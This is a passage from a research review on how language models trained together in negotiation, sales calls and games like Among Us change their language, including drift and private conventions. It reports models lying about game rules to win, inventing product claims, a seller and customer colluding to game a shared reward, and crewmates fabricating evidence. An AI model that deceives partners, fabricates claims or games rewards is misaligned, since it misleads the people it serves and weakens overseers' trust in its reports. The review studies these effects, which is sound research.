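A cooperative version of the game, in which Piche and colleagues rewarded both players for their combined points, is more informative. The players reached the maximum score, which requires them to exchange information about their hands. The researchers trained other agents with Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that adjusts each agent's updates to account for its partner's gains. These agents cooperated with the separately trained cooperative players, so the two groups could evidently understand each other's messages. When the researchers chatted with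 the Advantage Alignment agents, the agents coped with different ways of describing a hand.

The training of the Advantage Alignment agents may have helped keep their messages clear. In about half of the games, the partner was an earlier saved version of the agent. A new code would have failed with a partner that had not yet learned it.

A Qwen model's messages became dishonest when Piche and colleagues trained it against a frozen GPT-5 nano. They used no KL penalty and ran the experiment only once because of its cost. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen model began to earn more than its opponent. In some games it misstated which hand beats which and claimed the more valuable role, and GPT-5 nano accepted the claim. The lies worked because GPT-5 nano still acted on what it read, so this is deception in ordinary English rather than language drift.

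### What changes without any training

Some of these changes can also occur when no model's weights change. Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, had models haggle over a balloon priced between $10 and $20. After each game, a critic, which was another copy of the model, gave one player three suggestions. That player's next prompt included the suggestions and its past dialogues, while its opponent, GPT-3.5, started each game with no record of earlier ones.

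Negotiators can write longer messages and invent selling points without being trained on reward. Over five games, the replies of both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 grew longer. Claude wrote more than GPT-4 but got worse prices and fewer deals, so length was not a reliable sign of skill. When a smaller Claude model was selling a balloon, a critic advised it to stress how special the balloon was. The model then claimed that "expert artisans" had made it, which nothing in the game's rules supported, and the price rose from $16 to $17.

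A competitive setting can also narrow models' vocabulary without further training. In *CORE*, Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 5,760 dialogues between pairs drawn from eight open models. The opening prompt told the models to solve a puzzle together, outwit an opponent in a negotiation or chat casually. On average, they used 1,059 distinct tokens in the cooperative setting, 1,163 in the competitive one and 1,699 in casual conversation, so the competitive vocabulary was about a third smaller than the casual one.

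Part of this difference must come from the topic, since a casual chat can turn to tuna rolls and a negotiation usually cannot. The study also offers little support for its claim that cooperation expands vocabulary while competition restricts it. By the raw count, cooperation produced the smaller vocabulary. The claim relies on Heaps' law, which describes how the number of distinct words V grows with the length n of a text:

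V = K · n^β

Here K and β are constants fitted to the text, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. A higher β means new words keep appearing at a faster rate. Pandey and colleagues found practically the same average β for cooperation (0.604) and competition (0.600), with standard deviations of about 0.1.

The vocabulary in GPT-3.5's semi-competitive games shrank over successive rounds. The prompt stayed the same from round to round, so a competitive prompt cannot explain the decline. The dialogues also got shorter, which could explain part of it, because shorter texts contain fewer distinct words. Under Heaps' law with β at 0.6, halving the amount of text reduces the expected vocabulary by about 34%, even if the style is unchanged. Liao and colleagues counted distinct words over 500 games per round, however long the games were. Comparing samples of equal length would show how much of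 the decline reflects a change in wording.

### Which changes count as drift

A useful test for language drift is whether a message would still work with a stranger who takes its words in their ordinary sense. Lower offers, blunt refusals and false claims about market prices all pass this test. So does a smaller vocabulary, if the remaining sentences are normal and keep their usual meaning. These changes may be undesirable, and inventing prices certainly is, but they are changes in strategy or style rather than language drift.

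It is less clear whether phrases of commitment change in meaning. "Final offer" normally warns that the speaker is about to stop bargaining. If a trained buyer uses the phrase in 100 negotiations and then raises its offer in 5 of them, the phrase is still a warning and the buyer is occasionally bluffing. If it raises its offer in 80 of them, the phrase has become a routine step in haggling. A partner trained alongside this buyer would learn to wait for the next offer, while a person might walk away. That would be pragmatic drift, much like the early negotiators who opened with "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. The counts of firm language in SocialRL cannot show whether this drift occurred, because they do not include what the model did next.

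The cooperative GPT-3.5 model is the strongest candidate for drift, because it did worse with people in later rounds while its copies still communicated well with each other. To test whether its language was responsible, researchers could give people enough time to read its later messages in full and ask them what split the model is proposing. If they answer correctly, the problem was the length of the messages or the model's strategy, and if they can't, the wording had become less clear.

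Wang and colleagues' study is a harder test of whether language stays stable than the others, because it trained two separate models that adapted to each other over whole conversations. Liu and colleagues trained only the buyer, *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* trained only the sellers, and SocialRL probably trained only one side too. Piche and colleagues trained both sides in self-play, but each player sent only one short message per round, and under the selfish reward those messages stopped affecting the result.

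## Do models trained together become understandable mainly to each other?

Models trained together adapt to each other, but there is only weak evidence that they develop a language of their own. In the most informative experiment, two co-trained models reached deals with each other far more often than either did with a copy of itself. Yet they did almost as well with strong models they had not trained with, which would be surprising if their messages made sense only to each other.

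Wang and colleagues ran this experiment with a method they call isolated bilateral reinforcement learning (IB-RL). They co-trained pairs of Qwen-3.5 models on Deal or No Deal and, separately, on simulated sales calls.

### Two models learning from one conversation

Both models learned through GRPO, with four conversations per scenario and a KL coefficient (β) of 0.02. In Deal or No Deal, they also received a penalty for invalid moves. They had no example negotiations to imitate, so they had to learn the game's format as well as how to bargain.

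The method is "isolated" because the agents share conversations but no part of the learning signal. Suppose agent 0 earns 8 points in one conversation and agent 1 earns 3, while their averages over the four conversations are 6 and 5. Training then makes agent 0's words in that conversation more likely and agent 1's less likely. A mask marks which tokens each agent wrote, so neither learns to produce the other's lines. Neither agent gains from the other's points, but both need a deal, so each still has a reason to be understood.

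Wang and colleagues added two safeguards because training is unstable when both sides keep changing. In 70% of training iterations, both agents faced the current version of their partner, and in the other 30%, one of them faced an earlier saved version. As in the experiment by Piche and colleagues, a new code would fail with these earlier versions, but a code older than the saved version would survive. They also staggered the updates. In the sales task, they updated the customer model half as often as the seller and at a tenth of the learning rate, so the seller had a steadier partner.

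### Deals with partners, copies and strangers

The table shows how the agents did on 1,000 new scenarios. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are large models that neither agent had negotiated with in training. "Value captured" is the share of the best possible joint total that the players obtained, counting failed games as zero. It equals the agreement rate times the average value of the deals.

| Players | 4B: deals (%) | 4B: value captured (%) | 9B: deals (%) | 9B: value captured (%) |
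|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 0 with agent 1 | 51.7 | 42 | 97.4 | 87 |
| Agent 0 with its copy | 64.4 | 30 | 71.9 | 64 |
| Agent 1 with its copy | 62.8 | 31 | 70.6 | 63 |
| Agent 0 with GLM-5.2 | 65.7 | 53 | 94.8 | 81 |
| Agent 1 with GLM-5.2 | 58.9 | 45 | 92.9 | 80 |
| Agent 0 with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.3 | 64 | 98.4 | 86 |
| Agent 1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.9 | 50 | 92.7 | 77 |

At 9 billion parameters, the partner gap is about 26 points of agreement when an agent is paired with a copy of itself instead of its training partner. The copy counts as a held-out partner because neither agent played itself in training. With the two large models, the gap is only 0.8 points for agent 0 and 4.6 for agent 1.

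The smaller training partners, with 4 billion parameters each, agreed with each other in 51.7% of games, less often than either did with its copy or with the large models. Only the larger models agreed more often with their training partner than with their copies.

However, the small partners' deals were worth 81% of the best possible total on average, while deals between copies were worth half or less. If failures to reach a deal count as zero, the partners captured 42% of the available value and the copies about 30%. The small agents may have adapted their offers to each other without learning to reach deals reliably. Since Wang and colleagues report only one pair at each size, some of the difference between sizes could also be due to chance.

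### A formula for the partner gap

The result that the gap is positive when high-reward conversations are unlikely with held-out partners follows from a formula that Wang and colleagues derived:

G = Cov(r(x), 1 − w(x))

Here x is a conversation between the trained model and its training partner, and r(x) is the trained model's reward. The weight w(x) is the probability that a held-out partner would write the partner's side of the conversation, divided by the probability that the training partner would. With several held-out partners, w(x) is the average of their ratios.

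For example, suppose the trained model proposes a split that gives it 8 points in the last round. The training partner accepts 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it asks a question, time runs out, and both sides get nothing. A held-out partner accepts 60% of the time and asks a question the other 40%.

For acceptance, w is 0.6/0.9, or 2/3, so 1 − w is 1/3. For a question, w is 0.4/0.1, or 4, so 1 − w is −3. The average of 1 − w is 0.9 × 1/3 − 0.1 × 3 = 0, which means that the covariance is simply the average of r × (1 − w):

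G = 0.9 × 8 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 0 × (−3) = 2.4

One can check this by subtracting the average scores, which are 7.2 with the training partner and 4.8 with the held-out one.

The calculation is the same whether the held-out partner fails to recognise a private code word or simply tends to check the numbers before accepting.

The formula also requires the training partner to have some chance of writing anything a held-out partner might write. Wang and colleagues state this condition the wrong way round. If the training partner always accepted, every training conversation would earn 8 points and the covariance would be zero, even though the true gap would be 8 − 4.8 = 3.2. Ordinary sampling from a language model gives almost any reply some probability, so the formula should usually hold, but an estimate from a limited sample could miss replies that the training partner rarely gives.

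### What else could explain the gap

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to optimising each agent for "its partner's specific conventions". That is plausible, but they did not analyse the wording of the Deal or No Deal messages, so the conventions could be about how to close a deal rather than what words mean.

The rules leave room for agents to develop habits in how they close a deal. Every concrete proposal must include a tagged line with the number of each item the speaker would receive. To finish, both agents must confirm matching allocations in another tagged line before the rounds run out. If agent 0 had learned to confirm first and agent 1 to wait for that confirmation, two copies of agent 1 might wait for each other until the game ended. A partner can also follow the offers by reading only the tagged lines and ignoring the English around them.

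The deals give some support to this explanation. When copies of the 9-billion-parameter agents did agree, their deals were worth about 89% of the best possible total, the same as deals between the co-trained partners, so the copies could evidently find good splits. This is only suggestive, though, because misunderstandings could have been concentrated in the games that ended without a deal.

Bargaining style may matter too. In deals between the partners, agent 1 received 81% of what it would have earned by taking every item, and agent 0 received 56%. In deals between copies of the same agent, each side received about 70%. One partner may have learned to be firm and the other to yield, and two firm negotiators can easily reach a deadlock. The frequent failures between two yielding negotiators are harder to explain, unless each waits for the other to make an offer.

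Models can also do badly with their own copies without any co-training. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Wang and colleagues prompted but did not train, agreed with itself in 75.3% of games and with GLM-5.2 in 84.4%. They also trained a 9-billion-parameter model against a frozen DeepSeek, so it had no learning partner with which to develop a convention. It agreed with DeepSeek in 86.4% of games but with its own copy in only 46.2%.

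Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, found a similar pattern in a game where untrained models share a stock of resources and get nothing if they claim too much. When the players' goals conflicted strongly, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 mini together obtained 79.8% of the best joint reward, compared with 63.7% for pairs of Sonnets and 68.2% for pairs of GPT-5 minis. Yao and colleagues suggest that differences in behaviour help when interests clash, since two copies of a model may both hold out for the same thing.

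Specialisation is another possible cause when partners learn different jobs. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models together for separate roles in a team. When they swapped two of the trained models, success fell from 96.0% to 6.0%. A model that has never practised a job may fail at it even if it understands every message. Wang and colleagues gave both negotiators the same instructions, so any division of labour between them would have had to develop during training.

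Two further experiments would help separate these explanations. The first would pair agent 0 with an agent 1 from another training run, to test whether each run produces its own conventions. The second would rewrite the English in each message but leave the tagged lines unchanged. If the partners still agreed in 97% of games, their agreement rate could not depend on the original wording.

### When training together brings no advantage

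In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on games such as Werewolves, in which most players try to identify a hidden team by talking and voting. In one version, a single player learned beside frozen teammates. In another, one model played the whole team, so all the teammates changed together. Both versions used a frozen Gemma model as the opponent.

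At test time, every player on the team was a copy of the same trained model. The version trained with frozen teammates had never played alongside its current self, yet it won 81.1% of the games it had trained on, compared with 80.3% for the version trained as a whole team. Learning together therefore gave the teammates no measurable advantage, even in familiar games. In games new to both versions, the one trained with frozen teammates won 54.4% and the one trained as a whole team won about 47%, so whole-team training may have produced habits that suited only the original games.

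Players on the hidden team also adapted to their opponent, a frozen Gemma model. Their win rate against Gemma rose from 51.9% to 74.4% during reinforcement learning, while their win rate against an unfamiliar Qwen model stayed at 37.5%. A model can therefore become good mainly against the opponent it trained with, even if that opponent isn't learning.

### Strong partners can hide a convention

The high scores with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek are good evidence that the 9-billion-parameter agents did not need a partner that knew a secret code, but weaker evidence that their messages had stayed ordinary. A strong model can guess what an odd phrase means from the tagged offer beside it, or confirm first when its partner seems to be waiting. A copy of the trained agent may be less flexible, so the same habit could prevent many deals between copies and almost none with a large model.

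Some models work well in mixed teams without being trained to do so. In *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game, players can't see their own cards, so they give each other hints. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested teams with one Grok 3 Mini player and the rest o4-mini. These teams scored higher than all-o4-mini teams (11.3 points) and lower than all-Grok teams (14.9 points). The result is preliminary, but it differs from results for conventional reinforcement-learning agents, which usually score much worse with unfamiliar partners.

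However, strong models cannot adapt to every convention. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had one model see a cat or a dog and another guess which it was. The first model could reveal the animal for a guaranteed 5 points, or signal with a light, in which case a correct guess earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, but in one failed game GPT-5.2 assumed that the light meant a dog. Neither model had any way to work out the other's rule, and pairs of different models averaged well below the guaranteed 5 points.

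Adding a stronger model to a trained team can also make the team perform worse. In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced a 1.5-billion-parameter member of a team solving mathematics problems with a stronger 8-billion-parameter model. Performance on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, immediately fell by 18%. First training the new model to behave like the old member avoided the drop.

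Wang and colleagues' agents succeeded with large models, so they are unlikely to be using an arbitrary code like the light signal. They may still use less arbitrary conventions that a strong partner can work out from context, and their success does not show that people could work these out too. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that agents which learn together may settle on opaque conventions that fail with people.

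Models can understand each other better than people understand them, even when the models weren't trained together. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had partners take turns describing abstract figures for each other to identify. Over five blocks of play, accuracy rose from 56% to 99% between copies of GPT-5, but only from 54% to about 70% between GPT-5 and people. Pairs of people improved from 81% to 93%. GPT-5 tended to describe shapes and angles, while people made comparisons such as "the ice skater". Asking GPT-5 to write short, humanlike descriptions helped only a little, so length and style did not fully explain the mismatch.

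The low accuracy at the start suggests that the GPT-5 pairs built their conventions during the game. No weights changed, so this was not language drift. But it means that even near-perfect communication between models can't replace a test with people. Wang and colleagues did not run such a test on their negotiators, but Liao and colleagues did, and found that their models reached agreement much less often with people than with copies of themselves.

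### What happened when seller and customer shared a reward

The sales task produced a clearer failure. One model played a seller who called a customer, played by the other model, and tried to get permission to continue on WeChat, a messaging app. Both models were first fine-tuned on about 50,000 real Chinese sales calls. DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the conversations, rewarding the seller mainly for the result and the customer for behaving realistically.

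Wang and colleagues then tested the 9-billion-parameter seller on 500 customers played by GPT-5.5, each of whom received three separate calls. After training with separate rewards, the seller succeeded at least once with 89.6% of the customers. After the seller and customer trained on a shared reward, it succeeded with 38.0%, compared with 62.8% before any reinforcement learning. The shared-reward seller also had a higher rate of false claims about cars and customers, at 23.9% compared with 8.5% under separate rewards.

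Wang and colleagues call the result collusion, in which the two models reinforced each other's habits and raised the shared score without getting better at sales. They do not quote the messages, but a customer that earns points for a sale has a reason to say yes to any pitch, and the seller would then stop learning which pitches persuade people. The word "yes" could keep its ordinary meaning throughout, so this would be reward hacking by the pair. It would count as drift only if particular phrases became cues for agreement.

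A shared reward need not have this effect. Piche and colleagues' cooperative players shared a reward and still communicated successfully with separately trained agents. In their game, fixed rules determined the value of each division of coins. In the sales calls, the customer's decision largely determined whether the call counted as a success, so a bad pitch could still succeed if the customer was helpful.

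In another variant, seller and customer kept separate rewards, but the algorithm compared both with a common average. Customer rewards in the main run were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 and seller rewards around 0.3, so nearly everything the customer wrote would rate above average and nearly everything the seller wrote below it. This damaged learning much less than giving both models the same goal did, and success fell only to 78.8%.

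### Repeated templates

Co-training on sales calls broke down without the earlier partners and the staggered updates. The seller's reward began to fall after about 25 iterations and did not recover, and its messages became repeated templates. Wang and colleagues stopped the run at iteration 39 of a planned 90. They had removed both safeguards at once, so it is unclear which mattered more.

Repeated templates may be a form of structural drift, but they were not an efficient private code, because the seller's reward fell as its language became less varied. Training broke down in a similar way when He and colleagues had one model play both teams in their social games. After about 90 updates, the model wrote until it reached the length limit, and restarting training did not help. All of their runs with frozen teammates finished without collapsing.

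Even the successful sales run changed how the models talked to each other. Wang and colleagues used a model that scores similarity of meaning to compare the customer's messages from different stages. The similarity was about 0.74 between early and late messages and about 0.86 among late ones. The customer had clearly changed what it said, but these scores can't show whether its words had acquired new meanings.

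The seller first got better and then worse at persuading a frozen copy of the original customer. But the final seller did better with GPT-5.5 than any seller trained against a frozen customer. A model can get worse with an old partner while getting better with a new one, so a falling score with a single partner is poor evidence that its language is becoming private.

### Conventions that people can follow

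Partner-specific language can also be useful. People who keep referring to the same thing soon shorten "the eighth floor patio of the computer science building" to "the patio". Models rarely do this without additional training. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), people went from about five turns per correct guess to about two, while models used about two throughout, relying on exhaustive descriptions.

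*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua et al., 2025) trained models to shorten their descriptions. A speaker based on Gemma-3-12B repeatedly described four images to a listener model, which guessed the image each description referred to. The speaker wrote four descriptions of each image, and the training favoured the shortest one that the listener understood over longer or unsuccessful ones. The listener was frozen, so a shorter description succeeded only if the listener could still interpret it from the earlier turns.

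People then took the listener's place. Over a game with photographs, the speaker's messages became 41% shorter and people's accuracy rose by 16%. With abstract figures, messages became 29% shorter and accuracy rose by 27%. People also responded faster to this speaker than to models that did not shorten their messages.

The speaker had to be rewarded for both success and brevity to learn short messages that were still useful to the listener. A speaker trained only for success was more accurate, but its messages grew 7% longer over a game. When the speaker was trained only for brevity, a GPT-5 mini listener's accuracy was close to chance.

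People also see these conventions form, since a new listener first gets a fuller description and then sees it become shorter. In co-training, however, a convention can build up in the models' weights over thousands of conversations that a newcomer never saw. The newcomer gets only the short form, and the trained model may not revert to the fuller one.

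## Does training for teamwork make messages shorter or harder to read?

Training agents to work as a team makes their messages much shorter when the set-up encourages brevity. When agents are rewarded only for the result, their messages often get longer, as they did in Liao and colleagues' cooperative games. Short messages can leave out information an outsider needs, but most published examples are still recognisably English. The worst exceptions come from a version of the game Among Us, in which small models wrote random tokens or, when a whole team trained together, nothing.

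Agents with a shared goal gain by informing each other, so they have a reason to write clearly. But only their teammates need to understand the messages. A shared reward also does not guarantee useful messages, as the collusion between seller and customer in IB-RL showed.

### A charge for every token

In *OPTIMA*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train language models for efficient teamwork. They used self-play, with one Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters in both roles. In some tasks, they split the background documents between the two agents so that neither could answer alone. In others, one agent solved a maths or science problem and the other criticised the solution.

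Training ran for six rounds of four steps each. The model generated several conversations about each question. The researchers ranked them by reward, kept the best one for each question if it scored above a threshold, and trained the model to imitate the conversations they kept. This is filtered behaviour cloning with a more elaborate score. A second version used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two replies to the same message and makes the one that led to a higher reward more likely relative to the other. A third version alternated between the two methods.

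The reward for a conversation was

R = R_task − λ_token · (tokens / tokens in the longest attempt) + λ_loss · (1 / loss)

R_task measures the quality of the answer. The loss measures how badly the original Llama model predicts a message. The formula uses the highest loss of any message in the conversation, so ordinary messages cannot offset a garbled one.

For example, suppose two conversations both reach a perfect answer, worth 1. The long one takes 200 tokens and has a loss of 1, and the short one takes 50 tokens and has a loss of 2.5. With λ_token at 0.6 and λ_loss at 1, which Chen and colleagues used for several tasks, the long conversation scores 1 − 0.6 + 1 = 1.4 and the short one scores 1 − 0.15 + 0.4 = 1.25. If the short conversation had a loss of 1.5, it would score higher than the long one, at 1.52. The reward therefore favours short messages as long as their loss under the original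 model stays fairly low.

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where a question requires facts from more than one document, untrained agents that debated in ordinary prose used 544 tokens per question. They scored 25.9 on F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. After alternating training, the agents used 55 tokens per question and scored 74.2.

Most of that saving probably came from the prompt rather than from training. The prompt told the agents that they do not "respond in natural language" and that extra tokens might kill the device they run on. Untrained agents given a similar instruction to use compact formats needed 118 tokens and had an F1 of 24.7. The instruction alone could therefore account for about 87% of the reduction in tokens, while training accounted for nearly all of the improvement in answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, agents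 used 478 tokens in prose, 221 with the instruction and 88 after training, so the instruction could account for about two thirds of the reduction.

Before the first round, the researchers also gave the model a head start by asking it to write in more than 20 formats, such as lists and JSON (a notation for structured data), and fine-tuning it on the best results with the format instructions removed. For maths they skipped this step and told the solver to think step by step, without asking it to be brief. The savings were smaller there: alternating training cut token use on grade-school problems from 515 to 247.

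### What happened without the readability term

Chen and colleagues also trained versions of the model with one reward term removed. The table gives each version's score (F1 for 2WikiMultiHopQA and accuracy for ARC-Challenge), with tokens per question in brackets.

| Task and training method | Full reward | No token charge | No readability term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, imitation | 72.4 (61) | 72.4 (290) | 69.7 (45) |
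| 2WikiMultiHopQA, DPO | 66.1 (36) | 72.9 (183) | 63.0 (55) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, alternating | 74.2 (55) | 63.5 (220) | 66.7 (38) |
| ARC-Challenge, imitation | 74.1 (92) | 74.2 (580) | 72.6 (70) |
| ARC-Challenge, DPO | 74.5 (98) | 75.5 (266) | 74.4 (81) |
| ARC-Challenge, alternating | 77.1 (88) | 76.9 (355) | 76.3 (63) |

Conversations were about three to six times as long without the token penalty as with it. They were also longer than those of the untrained agents that followed the compact-format instruction, even though the prompt still included an instruction to be brief. Rewarding success and readability therefore seems to have made the model write more.

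Without the readability term, conversations became shorter in five of the six cases, and scores fell in all six. Some of the drops are small enough that they could be due to chance. Still, text that looked ordinary to the original model seems to have helped the agents do the task, because if an unusual code had helped them, removing the term should have raised their scores.

The printed messages suggest why. One question asked which of two films came out more recently, and each agent had the date of one film. Without the readability term, one agent sent just "1968" and an answer, and the other sent "2011" and the same answer. With the term, each agent first sent a small table with its film's title and release year. A stranger can understand the table, even though it isn't prose, but can't tell which film a bare year belongs to. Without the term, the first agent also gave its answer before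 it had seen its partner's date.

In a science example, the agents had to name the event that changes the Earth's surface most slowly. Without the readability term, one agent wrote "Volcano: longest-lasting" and its partner accepted the wrong answer. With the term, the first agent made the same mistake but explained its reasoning in three short sentences, and its partner corrected the answer to wind. Chen and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the difference, so they don't show how often it occurred.

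The clipped messages show mild structural drift. The words keep their usual meaning, but they no longer form full sentences, and some of the information is lost. Chen and colleagues describe a similar change over the course of training with the full reward. The original model's exchanges were repetitive and unfocused. The first trained version wrote more orderly messages but added unnecessary detail, which later versions removed while keeping the structure. By the fourth round of one science debate, the agents were leaving out steps that a reader could infer.

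No person or independent model tested whether the messages were readable. The original Llama's loss is weak evidence of readability because it was part of the reward. If that model's prompt also included the instruction to avoid natural language when it scored the messages, it may have assigned a low loss to clipped notation.

### Learning to find the imposter

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) rewarded messages in the game Among Us according to their effect on other players' beliefs. Four crewmates carry out tasks in a grid of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. When a player reports a body, everyone speaks twice and then votes on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish their tasks.

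Every player was a copy of RWKV, a recurrent language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A recurrent model keeps a running summary of earlier text instead of going back over all of it, so it takes less compute to train on games that last tens of thousands of tokens. The researchers used no examples of human play. They rewarded crewmates for winning and finishing tasks, applied a KL penalty for diverging from the original model, and added two further training signals.

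The first signal trained crewmates to listen. Before the discussion and after each message, the program queried every crewmate about whom it would vote for. Training then raised the probability p that the crewmate assigned to the real imposter, by minimising −log p.

The second signal rewarded speaking. After a crewmate sent a message, its reward was the change in the total probability that living crewmates gave to the real imposter. If three crewmates gave the imposter probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 before the message and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 after it, the total rose from 1.2 to 1.8 and the speaker's reward was 0.6. Imposters received the opposite reward, so they learned to mislead.

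Untrained crewmates won less than 20% of games, even with a 7-billion-parameter version of the model. Crewmates trained with both the listening and speaking signals won about twice as often as those trained by reinforcement learning without either. Most of the improvement came from learning to listen rather than from the speaking reward. When crewmates and imposters trained in turn against earlier versions of each other, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the random seed.

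Training made the messages easier to follow. The original model lapsed into role-play, while trained crewmates accused players by name and gave evidence such as "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)". But they often made up the evidence. In one sample game, a crewmate wrote that Player Orange had killed Player Red, who was alive and taking part in the discussion. The crewmates still voted out Orange, who was the imposter.

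Sarkar and colleagues found that naming a player generally made others more likely to vote against that player. This could hide pragmatic drift. If crewmates respond only to the name, any statement about Player Orange works as an accusation. One could test this by replacing "Player Orange killed Player Red" with a sentence that clears Orange and checking whether the votes change.

### Random tokens and silence

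The crewmates' messages stayed in English only after Sarkar and colleagues had dealt with three failures. In one, the KL penalty was too weak, and all the models trained by reinforcement learning began to write random tokens within a few iterations. They also stopped improving at the game, so the random tokens were not an efficient private code. After careful tuning, the researchers set the penalty's coefficient to 0.05.

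The second failure occurred when all the crewmates trained at the same time. Sometimes they learned to say nothing in discussions and ended their turns with a blank line. The imposter had not learned this rule and kept talking, so the crewmates voted against the only player who spoke. This strategy won nearly every game in the first iteration.

Silence had come to mean "I am a crewmate". This is pragmatic drift in a pretrained language model, and it happened because staying silent earned more reward than talking. The convention was also easy to discover, because it required no new vocabulary and a model can end a turn early by chance. It would have failed if an imposter had known the rule or if a crewmate had not learned it.

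To prevent this, the researchers froze one crewmate, which had learned to identify imposters but did not adapt to its teammates. If the others voted out anyone who spoke, they would risk ejecting this crewmate too. The frozen crewmate plays a similar role to the earlier saved partners in negotiation training.

The third failure arose because the same model chose moves and wrote chat messages. Each move in the game has its own token, and rewarding good moves made those tokens more likely everywhere, including in the chat. Sarkar and colleagues corrected this by also training the model to predict its next observation, which gave it continued practice in writing ordinary descriptions. That training may also explain why the trained crewmates' evidence resembled the game's own reports.

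Sarkar and colleagues describe these failures as they saw them during development, but do not report how many runs failed or print the broken messages. A stronger model might need a weaker penalty to keep writing English. The silence convention seems to depend less on the model's size, because any model can learn to leave a turn blank.

### Three causes of short messages

Messages can become shorter because the reward penalizes length, because a length limit cuts them off, or because shorter messages help the agents succeed. Only the last case would show that the agents had found a better way to communicate.

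Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Debate, Train, Evolve*, used an explicit reward for brevity. Several models first debated a question until they agreed or took a majority vote. The researchers then trained one of them with GRPO to reach the group's answer alone, with a KL coefficient of 0.02, and returned it to the group for the next debate. Its reward was

r = 2 · [matches the group's answer] + 0.5 · [correct format] + 0.5 · exp(−length/120)

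Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and length is in tokens. Cutting an answer from 240 tokens to 120 raises the last term from 0.07 to 0.18. That gain of about 0.12 is small compared with the 2 points for a matching answer, so the shorter answer increases the average reward only if it lowers the chance of a match by less than about 6 percentage points.

GRPO can make such small differences matter more. Suppose a group contains four matching answers in the correct format, two of 193 tokens and two of 220. The shorter answers get a reward of 2.60 and the longer ones 2.58. Because GRPO scores answers relative to their group, the shorter ones end up with +1 and the longer ones with −1, even though their rewards differ by only 0.02. Once a model nearly always gets a question right, length may be the main thing it still learns from.

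It is unclear how much this happened. The paper's implementation appendix omits the brevity term from its list of rewards, and the main results do not include answer lengths. The trained model also wrote its answers without a partner, so the experiment is closer to training a model to reason briefly than to joint training.

Token limits can have a similar effect. A model that reaches the limit before answering usually gets no reward, so training favours messages that fit. *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) co-trained models to discuss maths and language questions, with a KL penalty and a reward from a verifier, a separate model that estimates whether an answer is correct. The trained models were limited to 300 tokens per response in maths and 250 in language, while an untrained baseline was allowed 600. If the trained models wrote less, the limit would be enough to explain it.

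Messages in Among Us were limited to 20 tokens, roughly the length of the longest ready-made phrases in the original game, so they had to be short. Even so, the trained crewmates often stopped before the limit. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) includes a maximum response length in its formal definition of teamwork. It would help if studies reported how often messages reach such limits before and after training.

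Outcome reward alone has usually made messages longer. When Chen and colleagues removed the token penalty, conversations got longer, although the readability term may have contributed. Messages also got longer in Vaduguru and colleagues' picture game when the speaker was rewarded only for success. Longer messages make sense when length isn't penalized, because an extra detail may help the partner. The main exception is silence in Among Us, which worked because it distinguished crewmates from the imposter.

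The training algorithm can also affect length even when the reward does not depend on it. *DecArena* (2026) trained collaborating agents with a version of GRPO that averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in each response, so each token in a 50-token response has four times the weight of a token in a 200-token response. This reinforces short responses more than long ones after a success, but it also discourages long responses less than short ones after a failure, so the overall effect on length depends on how often the agents succeed.

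The KL penalty in *DecArena* pulls the agents towards the model produced by supervised training. It therefore helps preserve the style of the supervised examples, whether they were written in full sentences or clipped notes.

### Gains in accuracy, but few transcripts

Most studies of cooperative training focus on whether the team succeeds. Park and colleagues report accuracy and how often agents changed wrong answers to right ones or right answers to wrong ones, but their main results do not compare the wording of messages before and after training. Without discussion, the trained models and the original each answered about 60% to 61% of maths questions correctly. By the third turn of a discussion, models trained only on language questions reached 72.0% in maths, compared with 64.0% for untrained ones.

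The models had therefore learned to make better use of each other's answers. A private convention could produce this gain, but it would have to develop in discussions of another subject and still work in maths. A simpler explanation is that the models got better at judging when to change an answer. Pairing a trained model with an untrained one would help test this explanation.

Srivastava and colleagues report an average gain of 8.92 percentage points on GSM-Plus, a set of difficult maths problems. Some of their other training runs failed badly. At one setting, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 81.73% to 0.15% on simpler maths problems after 10,000 steps. The accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model was writing gibberish or had merely stopped marking its final answer correctly, but a few printed answers would.

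Zhao and colleagues raised accuracy on planning tasks from between 14% and 47% to at least 96%, but a planning score does not measure whether the agents' messages changed. Many efforts to improve the training algorithm also leave that question open. MAGRPO, for example, adapts GRPO to agents that write or code together. It treats each complete response as a single action and gives all the agents the same reward, according to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that later researchers found ordinary GRPO can be unstable with several agents and adjusted the rewards for each agent separately. This may stabilise learning without making messages clearer to people.

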